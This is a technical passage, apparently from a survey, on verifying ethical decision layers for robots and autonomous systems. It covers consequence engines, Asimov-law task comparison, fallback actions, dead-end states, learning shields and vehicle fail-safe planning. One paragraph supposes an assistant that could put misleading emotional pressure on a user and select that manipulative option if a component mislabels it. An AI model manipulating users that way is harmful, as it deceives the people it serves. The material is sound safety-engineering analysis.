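filter([*h*, *rest*], *A*) = filter(*rest*, best(*h*, *A*))

The function "best" keeps the actions that are least severe for one actor. The function "filter" applies "best" for the first actor on the priority list, repeats this on the remaining actions for the next actor, and stops when the list is empty.

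Suppose a person is walking towards a hole and the robot has three possible actions.

| Action | Predicted outcomes | Human's total | Robot's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on to its goal | Human falls in hole | 10 | 0 |
| Step into the human's path | Human and robot collide | 4 | 4 |
| Dive across the hole at the human | Human and robot collide, robot falls in hole | 4 | 14 |

With the human first on the list, the lowest human total is 4, so the filter removes "carry on". The robot's totals for the remaining two actions are 4 and 14, so the filter removes "dive", which has the higher total, and the robot steps into the person's path. If the robot came first on the list, its lowest total would be 0 and it would carry on. When several actions remain, the engine returns all of them and a separate function picks the one that brings the robot closest to its goal.

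The filter never trades harm to a human against harm to the robot, however unequal the two are. Dennis and colleagues point out that it therefore can't allow a robot to move slightly too close to someone to avoid its own destruction. The engine does add up severities among humans, because it treats them as one kind of actor. With a collision scored at 4 and a person in the hole at 10, it ranks two people suffering collisions (8) as less bad than one person in the hole, but three collisions (12) as worse. This moral judgment depends on the chosen scores, because the priority list leaves it open.

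To verify the engine on its own, Dennis and colleagues gave it four abstract actions. Each action could have any combination of four outcomes: human in the hole, robot in the hole, human in a collision, robot in a collision. That makes sixteen yes-or-no facts, and the model checker explored all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations of them. They proved that if the engine selects an action that puts the human in the hole, every other action would too. They also proved that if it selects an action that puts the robot in the hole, every other action puts the human in the hole, puts the robot in the hole or involves the human in a collision. They report similar theorems for the remaining outcomes.

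Like the aircraft properties, the theorem about the robot falling in would miss some wrong choices. In the example above, an engine that chose "dive" would satisfy it, because carrying on puts the human in the hole and stepping into the human's path causes a collision. A stricter property would require that no other action has a lower total for the human than the chosen one, and that no action with the same human total has a lower total for the robot. The same 65,536 combinations would be enough to check it. But they would not test how the engine adds up harm to several people, because each action can put "the human" in the hole only once.

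The same paper also reports results for the engine in a small grid world, but those depend on the positions of the robot and the people.

### Comparing tasks under Asimov's laws

Bremner and colleagues verified the decision module of a layer that ran on a real humanoid robot. The module compares tasks two at a time and chooses the one that keeps the human further from danger. If the tasks are equal on that, it chooses the one that brings the robot closer to the objective a person has ordered, and if they are still equal, the one that keeps the robot further from danger. These three criteria correspond to Asimov's three laws. If the tasks are equal on all three, the module chooses the one with the shorter walk when the human is close to danger, and otherwise the one with the longer wait at the point where the robot would intercept the human.

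Each law has a threshold, and the module treats every result beyond it as good enough. In most of the experiments, the threshold for the human was 1.5 metres from danger, so a task that kept the person 2 metres away counted as no better than one that kept them 1.6 metres away. The thresholds are therefore part of the robot's ethics. Bremner and colleagues note that a high threshold for the robot's own danger would make it more likely to protect itself.

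Writing *x* ◁ *y* for "*x* beats *y*", the module's rule is:

if there is a task *x* such that *x* ◁ *y* for every other task *y*, make *x* the current task.

The rule fires only if one task beats all the others, so the comparison has to be transitive (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C) and antisymmetric (A and B can't beat each other). If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, no task beats both of the others, and the module selects nothing. An exact tie for first place would have the same effect. Bremner and colleagues exclude ties by assuming that no two tasks have the same walking distance or waiting time.

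A reasonable-looking comparison can easily produce such a cycle. Suppose a designer treats two tasks as equally safe whenever the human's distances from danger differ by no more than 10 centimetres. Task A leaves the human 1.00 metre away, B leaves them 1.08 metres away and C leaves them 1.16 metres away. A brings the robot closest to its objective, followed by B, then C. A beats B because they count as equally safe and A is better for the objective. B beats C for the same reason. But C beats A because it leaves the human 16 centimetres farther from danger, which exceeds the 10-centimetre margin. Bremner and colleagues' thresholds avoid this problem because they cap each score at a fixed value, and the capped scores still have a consistent order.

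They checked the module in the case where a person has ordered the robot to pursue an objective. Put into words, the properties for any two tasks are:

- First law: if the module chooses task 1, then task 1 keeps the human out of significant danger or task 2 puts the human in greater danger.
- Second law: if the module chooses task 1 although it leaves the robot further from its objective than task 2, then task 2 puts the human in more danger.
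- Third law: if the module chooses task 1 although it puts the robot in more danger than task 2, then task 2 leaves the robot further from its objective or puts the human in more danger.
- Some choice: eventually the module makes one of the tasks current.

The three properties about the laws are stricter than those for Ethan and the consequence engine. Together they rule out every choice that violates the order of the laws, though they don't cover the final preference for a shorter walk or a longer wait.

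With two tasks, the checker explored 1,192 states and proved each law in under a minute. With three tasks, Bremner and colleagues stopped it after a week. The "some choice" property failed quickly because the verification environment answered each comparison independently, which produced cycles. They then restricted the environment to transitive and antisymmetric answers. Under that restriction, all four properties held for three tasks, with about 1.7 million states and roughly three days of computing for each property. They also give informal proofs that the real comparisons satisfy the restriction, given basic assumptions about how objects behave in space.

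The growth comes from comparing every pair of tasks. Each of the three laws can favour either task or neither, and the last comparison always favours one, so a pair has 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 possible sets of answers. Two tasks make one pair, three tasks make three pairs with 157,464 combinations, and five tasks make ten pairs with about 2 × 10¹⁷. Even if the answers must form consistent rankings, five tasks allow about 19 billion combinations.

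In Bremner and colleagues' account of their experiment, the robot compared five tasks when it had to rescue someone. Its controller proposed two destinations, and the layer's planner added three points at which to intercept the human. They argue that three tasks are enough to verify the layer because the planner adds three, but this leaves out the controller's two. Mathematics covers part of the gap, since any finite set of tasks with a strict and consistent ranking has one task that beats all the others. It is still unproved that the program handles five tasks as correctly as it handles three.

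### Checking the program or a translation of it

Ethan and the rebuilt consequence engine run on Java, so the model checker could run the programs themselves. That takes much longer than checking a simplified model, but the proof applies to the actual code. But neither program had controlled a real machine. Ethan flew only hypothetical aircraft, and Winfield's robots ran the Python version of the engine, which used weighted scores.

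Bremner and colleagues' module controlled a real robot, but it was written in Python, which their checker couldn't run. They wrote a translator that turns the module's rules into Java data structures, and they rebuilt in Java the cycle in which the module receives information and applies a rule. The proof therefore depends on the translator and the rebuilt cycle being faithful to the Python original, and Python has no official mathematical definition against which to prove that they are. To keep the translation simple, they restricted how programmers may write the rules. For example, the action part of a rule can't contain loops or "if" statements.

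They acknowledge that this combined the disadvantages of both methods. The checker was as slow as one that examines real programs, but it examined only a model. They recommend building a checker for Python itself, or running the module on a version of Python that works inside Java. However, the translator is automatic and reusable, so a programmer who changes the rules can check them again without writing a new model by hand.

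The translation also leaves some of the ethical code outside the proof. The Python functions that measure distances and apply thresholds stay in the verification environment, which supplies their answers as inputs, so the proof would not detect an error in them. For example, the inequalities in the paper's formal definition of the comparisons are the reverse of those in its explanation. Read literally, the definition prefers the task that brings the human closer to danger. The robot did protect the human in the experiments, so the mistake is probably only in the printed formula, but all the proofs would still have succeeded if the program had contained it.

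### Checking the rules with fuzzy Petri nets

Some layers use rules that lead from a situation to an action, with no ranking of options to verify. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2025) checks such rules for a care robot whose patient refuses medication. The robot can accept the refusal, try again later or try again now. It rates the severity of the illness and the patient's mental condition, works out a level of risk and chooses based on that risk.

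The rules use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. An illness might be "high severity" to degree 0.9, for instance. Dyoub and Lisi convert the rules into a Petri net, a diagram in which circles represent statements and bars represent the rules that connect them. They then trace which statements can follow from which and look for four faults:

- missing rules, which leave a condition that nothing can establish or a conclusion that nothing uses
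- contradictory rules
- circular rules
- redundant rules

The robot has twelve simple rules, nine of which cover every combination of three levels of severity and three mental conditions. The check found no faults.

Dyoub and Lisi then compared the rules with a reference model drawn up with domain experts, and did find faults. The experts wanted the robot to try again later if the long-term consequences of missing the medication were medium or high, even when the immediate risk was low. The robot's rules ignored long-term consequences, so in such cases it would have accepted the refusal. After adding the missing rules, Dyoub and Lisi tested two cases. In one, the experts required "high risk" to be true to a degree above 0.7, and the model gave 0.72. In the other, they required the same for "try again later", but the model gave only 0.64, so it still needed correction.

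This method can find gaps in a set of rules before anyone writes the program that applies them. It offers less assurance about a finished layer, because Dyoub and Lisi had implemented only the risk assessment and were still working on the rest. A set of rules can be free of all four structural faults and still lead to the wrong recommendation, as the care robot's rules did.

### Inputs that the proofs take as given

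In all of these proofs, something outside the verified component supplies the options and describes them. Ethan's designers programmed stand-in planners separately for each scenario, so they wrote the annotations that Ethan received. The consequence engine relies on a simulator that looks one action ahead. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the engine can't detect an action that leads to a situation where every later action is unethical.

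Descriptions are especially difficult when they involve judgement. Drechsler and Plump imagine an assistant that can either put misleading emotional pressure on a user or present the facts and let the user decide. Their program selects the honest option without a special rule about persuasion, but only if another component has already labelled the pressure as manipulation. If that component labels the pressure as harmless, the program may apply its rules correctly and still select the manipulative option.

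## Checking that the underlying system offers a compliant option

A layer that satisfies the selection claim will still break a rule if none of the options it receives is compliant. This can happen even when the robot is physically able to comply, because the planner may simply not have proposed the right action. (Dead ends, which a robot reaches over several decisions, are a separate problem.)

### Why a veto is not enough

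A veto can enforce prohibitions, as long as doing nothing breaks none of them, but it cannot enforce duties to act. Asimov's first law contains both kinds of rule, since it forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm through inaction. Bremner and colleagues conclude that an ethical layer must be proactive, meaning that it can start an action of its own when inaction would break a rule.

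*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes an example in which a robot and a human are both heading for a hole. The robot can turn left, go straight on, move ahead to the right or stand still. Turning left and standing still are safe for the robot, but the human falls in unless the robot moves ahead to the right and causes a low-speed collision.

Now suppose that the controller never proposes moving right. The paper's rule first checks whether the human is equally safe under every action and, if so, returns the actions that are safe for the robot. Without the collision on the list, the human falls in whatever the robot does and so counts as "equally safe". The layer then returns turning left and standing still. It has followed its rule exactly, but its output doesn't show that an option was missing.

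Dennis and Fisher found in 2018 that most of the systems they surveyed only vetoed or ranked the options they received. Even Arkin's governor, which can adjust a strike, cannot replace it with a different action, such as a warning to civilians.

Designers have four main ways to supply the missing options.

| Source of options | Cost | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| List every action | Computing time grows with every place, speed or movement added | Every listed action may break a rule |
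| Sample some actions | Somebody must decide which ones to sample | The sample may miss the compliant action |
| Let the layer generate its own | The layer needs a planner designed around its rules | The planner may find nothing, and it needs its own proof |
| Keep a fallback action | The robot often abandons its task | The fallback may itself break a rule in some states |

### Listing every action

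Winfield and colleagues tested their consequence engine on e-pucks, small wheeled robots. Robot A had the engine, and robot H stood in for the human. H drove straight ahead and avoided obstacles, but it could not detect the "hole", a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. A could save H by driving close enough to trigger H's obstacle avoidance, which turned H aside. A tracking system supplied the robots' positions, and a laptop ran the simulations.

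Each option was a point for A to drive to. Every half second, the engine simulated the next 10 seconds for each point. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could cover 300 simulated seconds in each half second, enough for 30 options. The designers therefore laid a grid of 6 by 5 points over one square metre around the hole and A's goal. Covering the whole 2.2 by 1.8 metre arena at the same spacing would have taken about 120 points, four times as many as the engine could simulate in time. A choice of three speeds at each point would have tripled the number of options. The engine evaluated only the points in a region that people had chosen beforehand, although Dennis and Fisher describe it as evaluating all possible actions.

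On its own, A avoided the hole in every run. When one stand-in human, H, was in danger, A diverted it every time. Winfield and colleagues then added a second, H2, and started H and H2 at the same distance from the hole. In 33 runs, A saved one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times.

A missing option does not explain the 14 failures, because A could have saved one of the two humans. Winfield (2014), in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, wrote that there was clearly time to do so. Videos showed A starting towards one human, then turning towards the other and losing the time it needed to reach either. Rescuing only one was not a compliant option in the strict sense, because the other human could still have fallen in. Neither account reports whether A could have saved both in any of the failed runs. A did save both in three other runs, but Winfield attributes this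 to chance, as A happened to finish the first rescue very quickly.

The 58 per cent therefore does not measure how often A had an acceptable option. A proof of the selection claim would not have ruled out the failures either, because when two rescues score almost the same, small changes in position can reverse their order. A could make a correct choice every half second and still save nobody. Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a rule for choosing between the humans because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds.

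In their 2015 paper, Dennis and colleagues put the rebuilt engine in a world small enough to list every move. The world was a five-by-five grid with a hole in the centre. At each step the robot could move in a straight line to any square, and each of two humans had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole. The model checker could not prove that the humans would stay out of the hole. In some states the hole lay between the robot and a human who was about to fall in. No single move could save that human, so even the complete list of moves contained no compliant option.

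Dennis and colleagues instead proved a weaker property: if the robot believes that a human is in danger and that it has a safe path to that human, the human does not fall in. In this small world, the safe-path condition is the claim that a compliant option is available, and the theorem assumes it.

### Sampling a few actions

When the action space is larger, designers must choose which actions to evaluate. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, used two Nao humanoid robots, one standing in for the human. The ethical robot considered at most five places to go: two fixed destinations and three equally spaced points on the path it expected the human to take. It discarded any point it could not reach before the human did. Vanderelst and Winfield justified the short list partly by speed of response and partly by research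 suggesting that people weigh only two or three strategies at a time.

In four experiments, the robot followed Asimov's laws as intended, including intercepting the human on the way to danger. But it could walk at 0.08 metres per second and the human at only 0.03, which made interception easy. With a faster human, the robot might have discarded all three points on the path, leaving only the two fixed destinations, and going to either might not have stopped the human.

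A preprint of this work, Vanderelst and Winfield's *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016), reports a test with two humans, each walking towards a different danger. Vanderelst and Winfield suggest that a reasonable robot would first stop the human closest to danger and then try to stop the other. Their robot went to the slower human, which they had not foreseen. The layer chose between single destinations, scoring each by the combined safety of the two humans, so stopping one and then the other was not an option. They hoped that formal verification would catch such surprises. But the layer did pick the highest-scoring option, so a proof that it does so would not have caught this one.

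The preprint also proposes a feedback loop. If the layer rejects every option, it sends the reasons back to the generator, which tries again. For example, if opening a door would hit somebody, the generator could propose warning that person first. Retrying makes a compliant option more likely to turn up, but each extra option is also another chance for a bad one to pass by mistake. Suppose the layer wrongly passes 1 per cent of bad options, independently each time. If the generator proposes 100 bad options, the chance that at least one passes is about 63 per cent. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) covers generators that retry like this and compares the problem to selection effects in statistics. It proposes certifying a whole set of actions together instead of checking each one separately.

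### Letting the layer generate its own options

Bremner and colleagues gave the ethical layer its own planner instead of making the controller list every possible action. Most settings have too many actions to list, and rewriting the controller for ethical purposes would lose the advantage of a layer that engineers can test separately.

1. The robot's controller proposes tasks, each of which is a place to go.
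2. A simulator predicts how close each task would let the human come to danger.
3. If every task lets the human come too close, the layer starts the planner.
4. The planner finds the earliest point on the human's predicted path that the robot can reach in time, and adds two equally spaced points further along.
5. The simulator evaluates these three interception points, and the layer compares them with the original tasks.

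The planner was tested on two Nao robots in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres. In the main rescue trial, the human walked towards a dangerous object. Both of the controller's proposals would have let the human come within the 1.5-metre safety threshold, so the planner added its three points. The furthest point would also have let the human come too close. Either of the other two would have kept the human safe, and the robot chose the one that kept the robot itself further from danger. It approached from the side because the simulator had misjudged walking times, but it replanned about once a second and still stopped the human. It then continued to its own goal.

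In another trial, the human had ordered the robot to go to the dangerous object, and the robot intercepted the human before obeying the order. A further trial used smaller safety distances and added the preference for a longer wait at the interception point. The robot chose a point closer to danger and met the human directly on the path. In the two remaining trials, the human stood still, so the robot had nobody to intercept.

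Bremner and colleagues describe one run of each experiment and call it representative of several. The trials therefore show that the planner can supply a compliant option, but they give no success rate. The robot was again faster than the human, walking at about 0.04 metres per second against 0.02. Suppose the human starts 2.5 metres from danger. The human stops when the robot comes within half a metre, which must happen before the human has walked one metre. At the trial speeds, the human takes 50 seconds to walk that metre, and the robot can cover 2 metres in that time. A real adult walking at 1.3 metres per second would cover the metre in less than a second, while the robot moved about 3 centimetres.

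The planner also starts only when every proposal endangers the human, so it would not start if every proposal broke only some other rule, such as the duty to obey. It runs as a separate process, outside the decision module that Bremner and colleagues verified. They acknowledge that its method of picking points does not generalise well and suggest a learning method that searches for better plans. Such a search would need a single score for each plan, which they had avoided in the decision module to make it easier to verify.

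Another approach is to write the extra action into the rule. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) built a layer for a robot that helps diabetic patients with rehabilitation exercises. One of its nine rules covers a patient who is not exercising. Normally the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. If the patient has done too few repetitions, it offers encouragement, and if it has already done that, it asks what the patient wants. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. Rules can also set a deadline and name a substitute action in case the robot misses it. This approach needs no search, but it supplies options only for situations the rule writers foresaw.

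### Keeping a fallback action

Control engineers often avoid depending on the generator. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the Simplex architecture, in which a high-performance controller normally runs the machine and a verified baseline controller takes over when safety is threatened. Predictive safety filters apply a similar idea to each command. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), they check whether the machine could still follow a backup path to a safe state after carrying the command out.

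Stopping is not always a safe fallback. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) points out that braking sharply may spill a hot drink and that freezing in mid-movement may make a robot unstable. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) treats a safe stop as something the machine must actively achieve, since suppressing the current action is not enough.

Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*, measured how the choice of fallback affects hazard and task completion. In their simulation, a learned controller moved a robot arm carrying a conductive object near a battery, which would short-circuit if the object bridged both terminals. They kept the safety rule fixed and changed only what the arm did after a rejected command. Holding still reduced the share of completed tasks by 28 to 30 percentage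 points compared with backing away, without reducing the hazard. Two gentler fallbacks, which stayed as close as possible to the original command, left substantially more hazard than backing away. One of these found no adequate correction in 9 per cent of its interventions, so it needed a second fallback, which was to hold still.

*Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) proves that a filter with a suitable fallback can keep a requirement achievable at every moment without ensuring that the machine ever achieves it. This is a further difficulty for duties to act, which therefore need deadlines. For example, a care robot that must deliver medicine at some point today could comply at each decision by waiting, until the day was over.

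### Ethical choices made before the layer

Dennis and Fisher object that a controller that pre-selects options is already using ethical considerations, and this objection applies directly to the Nao experiments. Walking to a point on somebody else's path doesn't help with the robot's own task, so those points were on the list of options only because the designers had already decided that the robot should consider stopping people.

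In Vanderelst and Winfield's 2016 version, the ethical layer includes the component that generates the options. In their 2017 version, the robot controller generates them by nearly the same method. A proof about "the ethical layer" would therefore cover the generator only in the 2016 version, although the robot behaves in much the same way in both. De Sanctis and colleagues draw a similar boundary by leaving severe physical problems during exercise to the robot's ordinary mission program, outside the ethical rules.

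If a care robot's planner never proposes calling a nurse, its designers have in effect ruled that action out, and a proof about the ethical layer will not show this. Every system that proposes actions leaves some out, so this is no reason to abandon separate layers.

### The test to apply

A verifier needs one of two proofs. Let *G*(*s*) be the options the generator returns in state *s*, *f*(*s*) the fallback action in *s*, and *C*(*s*), as before, the set of compliant options.

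- Generator proof: in every reachable state, *G*(*s*) ∩ *C*(*s*) ≠ ∅.
- Fallback proof: in every reachable state where the layer might use the fallback, *f*(*s*) ∈ *C*(*s*).

Proving that the generator offers a compliant option requires a model of the generator and of the situations it will face. Bremner and colleagues' paper gives no such proof for its planner. The model would have to include limits on how fast people move and how close to danger they start.

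The fallback proof works even if the generator is opaque. However, the layer will use the fallback whenever no proposal looks compliant, including when a false annotation makes a compliant proposal look non-compliant. If nobody can predict what the generator will propose, the fallback therefore has to be compliant in every reachable state. Standing still fails this test in the e-puck arena, because a human may be heading for the hole. But the fallback can vary with the state. A delivery robot might stop at once when empty but slow down gradually when carrying hot drinks, and the verifier would then check each case separately.

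Arkin's governor always has a compliant option because its rules permit holding fire in every state. If its designers added a duty to defend civilians under attack, holding fire would violate that duty in some states, so it would no longer guarantee a compliant option.

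## Checking that a compliant choice now does not remove every compliant choice later

A layer can pick a compliant action at every decision and still steer the machine into a dead end, a state where no available action is compliant. The availability claim covers every reachable state, so a verifier also has to check how each choice affects the actions available later.

### How the robot's first move trapped a human

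The five-by-five grid in Dennis and colleagues' 2015 paper contains such a case. The robot and two humans start in a column along one side, and the robot cannot reach its goal in one move. Model checking proved that the robot always reaches its goal, but for the humans it proved only the property that applies when the robot believes it has a safe path to the person in danger.

They then exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. Human 1 never fell, but human 2 fell with probability 0.71875. The conditional property still held for both humans because, whenever both were in danger at once, the hole lay between the robot and human 2. The robot then had no safe path, so the property did not apply.

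The robot's first move was part of the reason the hole was in the way. The robot could not detect any danger until a human had taken at least one step, so it based its first decision on distance to the goal. It always moved to the far corner, the closest point to the goal that it could safely reach. Dennis and colleagues blame this move for human 2's high chance of falling. They say the outcome would have been different if the robot had picked at random among the safely reachable points equally far from the hole.

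We can infer little about real robots from the figure of 0.71875, because the simulated robot could cross the whole grid in one step. The problem has a more general cause, which is that the engine looks only one action ahead and so cannot detect a move towards a dead end. Proving the selection claim would not have exposed this problem, because the far corner was a correct choice under the engine's rules.

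### Deleting the dead ends

The standard remedy is to work backwards from the dead ends. An engineer starts with the set of all states in which the machine is breaking no rule, then deletes each state that has no compliant action whose possible successors are all in the set. Deleting one state can leave another without such an action, so the engineer repeats the step until there are no more states to delete.

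Let *K* be the set of states that break no rule, *A*(*s*) the set of compliant actions available in state *s*, and Post(*s*, *a*) the set of all states that might follow action *a* in state *s*. The sign ⊆ means "is contained in".

*V*₀ = *K*

*V*ₙ₊₁ = {*s* ∈ *V*ₙ : Post(*s*, *a*) ⊆ *V*ₙ for some *a* ∈ *A*(*s*)}

If the model has finitely many states, the process must stop, because every round except the last removes at least one state. The surviving set, *V*, is known in game theory as the winning region of a safety game between the machine and its surroundings, and in control engineering as a control-invariant set.

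For example, a hospital robot makes delivery rounds from a hall, through one of two corridors and back. It must stay a metre away from people and never stop on an emergency route, which includes the hall and both corridors. The wide corridor always has room to pass people at that distance. The narrow corridor is quicker, and entering it breaks no rule while it is empty. But someone may then step out of a doorway, leaving the robot without enough room to pass them in either direction. Driving on or reversing might break the distance rule, and stopping would break the rule against stopping.

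| Round | States that survive | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Hall, narrow corridor, wide corridor | The robot breaks no rule by being in any of them |
| 1 | Hall, wide corridor | The narrow corridor has no action that is sure to comply |
| 2 | Hall, wide corridor | Each still leads to the other, so the process stops |

A layer that checks one action at a time accepts both corridors and sends the robot down the quicker one, but a layer that uses *V* rejects the narrow corridor while the robot is still in the hall.

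From any state in the surviving set *V*, the machine has a compliant action whose every outcome is also in *V*, so it can keep complying for ever. No strategy can guarantee this from a deleted state, because whatever compliant action the machine takes, the surroundings may move it to a state deleted in an earlier round, and so on until it has no compliant action left. The method therefore rules out no more than necessary, given the model.

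For the layer, a compliant option now has to satisfy a stricter definition:

*C*⁺(*s*) = {*a* ∈ *A*(*s*) : Post(*s*, *a*) ⊆ *V*}

A verifier must show that the machine starts in *V* and that at least one offered option or the fallback action is always in *C*⁺(*s*).

### Shields for learning systems

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect reward, and a system in training will try harmful actions unless something stops it. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, used the winning region to build a shield against such actions. In their example, a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before it reaches the edge.

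The worked example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre a second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in while a valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield prevents the system from opening the valve above 93 litres. At 94 litres, three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would fill the tank, and closing the valve early would break the three-second rule. The shield also keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because closing it at 3 could leave the tank empty three seconds later. Solving a game with 602 states produced both limits, which the rules do not state.

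A shield can sit before the learning system and give it a list of safe actions, or sit after it and replace an unsafe choice. The learning system can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. If none is safe, the shield supplies a safe action itself, so the learning system does not have to propose a compliant one.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield always has at least one action to allow. They also prove that it interferes as little as possible, because for every action it blocks, some environment that fits the model could turn that action into a violation. The proofs depend on the model of the environment but not on the internals of the learning system. If the environment does something the model excludes, the machine wins the game by definition, and the shield no longer guarantees anything.

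In their experiments, computing a shield took two seconds or less for two small grid worlds, a simulated car and the tank. The car without a shield was still crashing into walls at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed. The shielded systems performed at least as well as the unshielded ones, and in most cases learned faster. The rules were prohibitions and deadlines written in temporal logic, such as one requiring a submarine in a video game to surface before its oxygen ran out. Other filters on learned policies use a logic of obligations.

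### Fallback manoeuvres proved safe in advance

A car cannot compute *V* for every possible traffic situation. Instead, several times a second, vehicle planners prove that the car's current position belongs to the set by finding one manoeuvre that leads from that position to lasting safety. In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff define safety recursively, much as the deletion method does. A state is safe if a collision-free path leads from it to another safe state.

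1. An ordinary planner proposes a motion, based on what other road users will most likely do.
2. The verifier computes every position that other road users could legally reach.
3. It finds the last point on the proposed motion from which the car can still escape any collision, and keeps the motion up to that point.
4. From there it plans a fallback manoeuvre to a safe state, such as standing still in a permitted area.
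5. If both parts pass the check, the car may carry out the combined plan. If not, the car continues with the last plan that passed, including its fallback.

The proof that the car never runs out of safe actions is by induction. In *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018), the car starts with a verified fallback and accepts a new plan only if that plan contains another verified fallback, so it always has a checked manoeuvre available. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) states two assumptions behind the same argument. The car must start in a safe state, and the predicted positions of other road users must include every position they could reach.

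In practice, that paper and Pek and Althoff both use traffic rules to limit the predictions. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020) calls the resulting guarantee legal safety, meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as others obey the rules. Pek and Althoff adjust the prediction when a particular driver misbehaves. They add that, after a collision, the method can show that someone else broke the rules. That may settle who is to blame, but an ethical rule against hitting pedestrians presumably also covers those who cross on red.

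The guarantee does not depend on a good planner, and an ethical layer over an opaque system needs the same independence. Pek and Althoff tested their verifier on a BMW 7-series that received random steering and acceleration commands. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* reports tests in urban scenarios recorded from real traffic, where the planner was unaware of other road users and the car still carried out only safe motions.

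This guarantee is harder to obtain when the rules include duties to act. The method works for a car because a parked car can stay parked without breaking a rule, so a manoeuvre of a few seconds that ends with the car parked proves safety for an unlimited time. A robot that must keep people out of a hole has no equivalent safe state while anyone is near the hole, because staying still could break its duty.

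A planner that waits for danger to appear before choosing a fallback can also act too late or stop unnecessarily. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews this reactive approach and a proactive one, which plans for several possible futures. Suppose a neighbouring car might cut in. A reactive planner drives normally and brakes once it detects the cut-in. A proactive planner chooses a first stretch of driving from which it can respond safely in either case, and commits to one response only when the other driver's intention becomes clear. In the grid example, a proactive robot would have looked for a first move from which it could still help whichever human walked towards the hole.

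Zheng and colleagues find that researchers usually handle physical hazards with formal guarantees, but rely heavily on testing for unfamiliar situations and for hazards that depend on the meaning of a scene. Many ethical rules concern hazards that depend on meaning in this way. A program can calculate where a pedestrian might be in two seconds, but it has no comparable way to set limits on when a patient might become distressed.

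### Shields built from learned or uncertain models

Alshiekh and colleagues say the main drawback of their method is that it needs a model. The model can be learned from data, but an error in it can then hide a dead end, where no compliant choice remains.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared shields built from a single estimate of each probability with their own shields, which use a range for each probability. They tested both on two versions of each of three simulated tasks, including the game Pacman, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action. With small and moderate samples, the shields built from single estimates often failed to meet the required safety level, even though the systems they protected earned high rewards. The shields built from ranges met that level, but with too few samples the ranges were so wide that no shield could satisfy the requirement,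 and the method returned none.

Rare outcomes are particularly hard to check by sampling. An outcome with a 1 in 1,000 chance has about a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in 1,000 samples, and it may be the one that leads to a dead end. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that no amount of sampling can prove that an unseen outcome is impossible. They therefore assume either that an engineer already knows which outcomes are possible, or that every possible outcome has a known minimum probability. A verifier should check the basis for whichever assumption is used.

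Reusing data is also a problem, because a set chosen to look safe on some data will tend to look safe when tested on that data again. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) uses one batch of data to enlarge the safe set and another to certify it, and changes the shield only if the enlarged set passes certification. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) learns, during the drive, the range of control inputs another driver is likely to use. As long as the driver's actual inputs stay within that range, the planner always has a workable plan, because at each step it can reuse the rest of its previous fallback.

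When a model contains probabilities, demanding perfect safety may forbid nearly everything, because almost any action has some tiny chance of ending badly. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Macák and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a small corridor with slippery cells and a pit. A classical shield allowed only 2 per cent of the actions chosen by a system that ignored safety, while a shield built to keep the chance of falling into the pit under 20 per cent allowed 97 per cent.

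A simpler kind of shield blocks an action only if it raises the risk by more than a set amount, so small increases can add up over many decisions. In one power-management task with a limit of 1 per cent, such a shield blocked nothing and the risk was 48 per cent.

Heck and colleagues also prove that, when the permitted risk lies strictly between 0 and 1, no shield can in general guarantee the limit without interfering with some acceptable policy, where a policy is a complete rule for what to do in each situation. Suppose chance sends a robot to ward A or ward B with equal probability, and in either ward it can act safely or do something that certainly breaks a rule. The permitted risk is 50 per cent, so a policy that breaks the rule in only one ward is within the limit, but a policy that breaks it in both is not. When the robot reaches ward A and proposes the violation, the shield cannot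 observe what it would have done in ward B. If the shield blocks the action, it may interfere with the policy that breaks the rule only in ward A. If it allows the action, it must block the violation in ward B, which interferes with the policy that breaks the rule only there.

Heck and colleagues address this by building a list of permitted choices, adding a new one only if the total risk stays within the limit. The result depends on the order in which they add the choices. For an ethical layer, whether a robot may take a risk with one patient could then depend on which risks its designers happened to consider first.

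### What the method costs

All of these methods need a model that covers everything the rules mention. For the hospital robot, that means people's movements, the doors and the emergency routes. If a rule concerned a patient's dignity, the model would also have to predict how each action would affect it several steps later.

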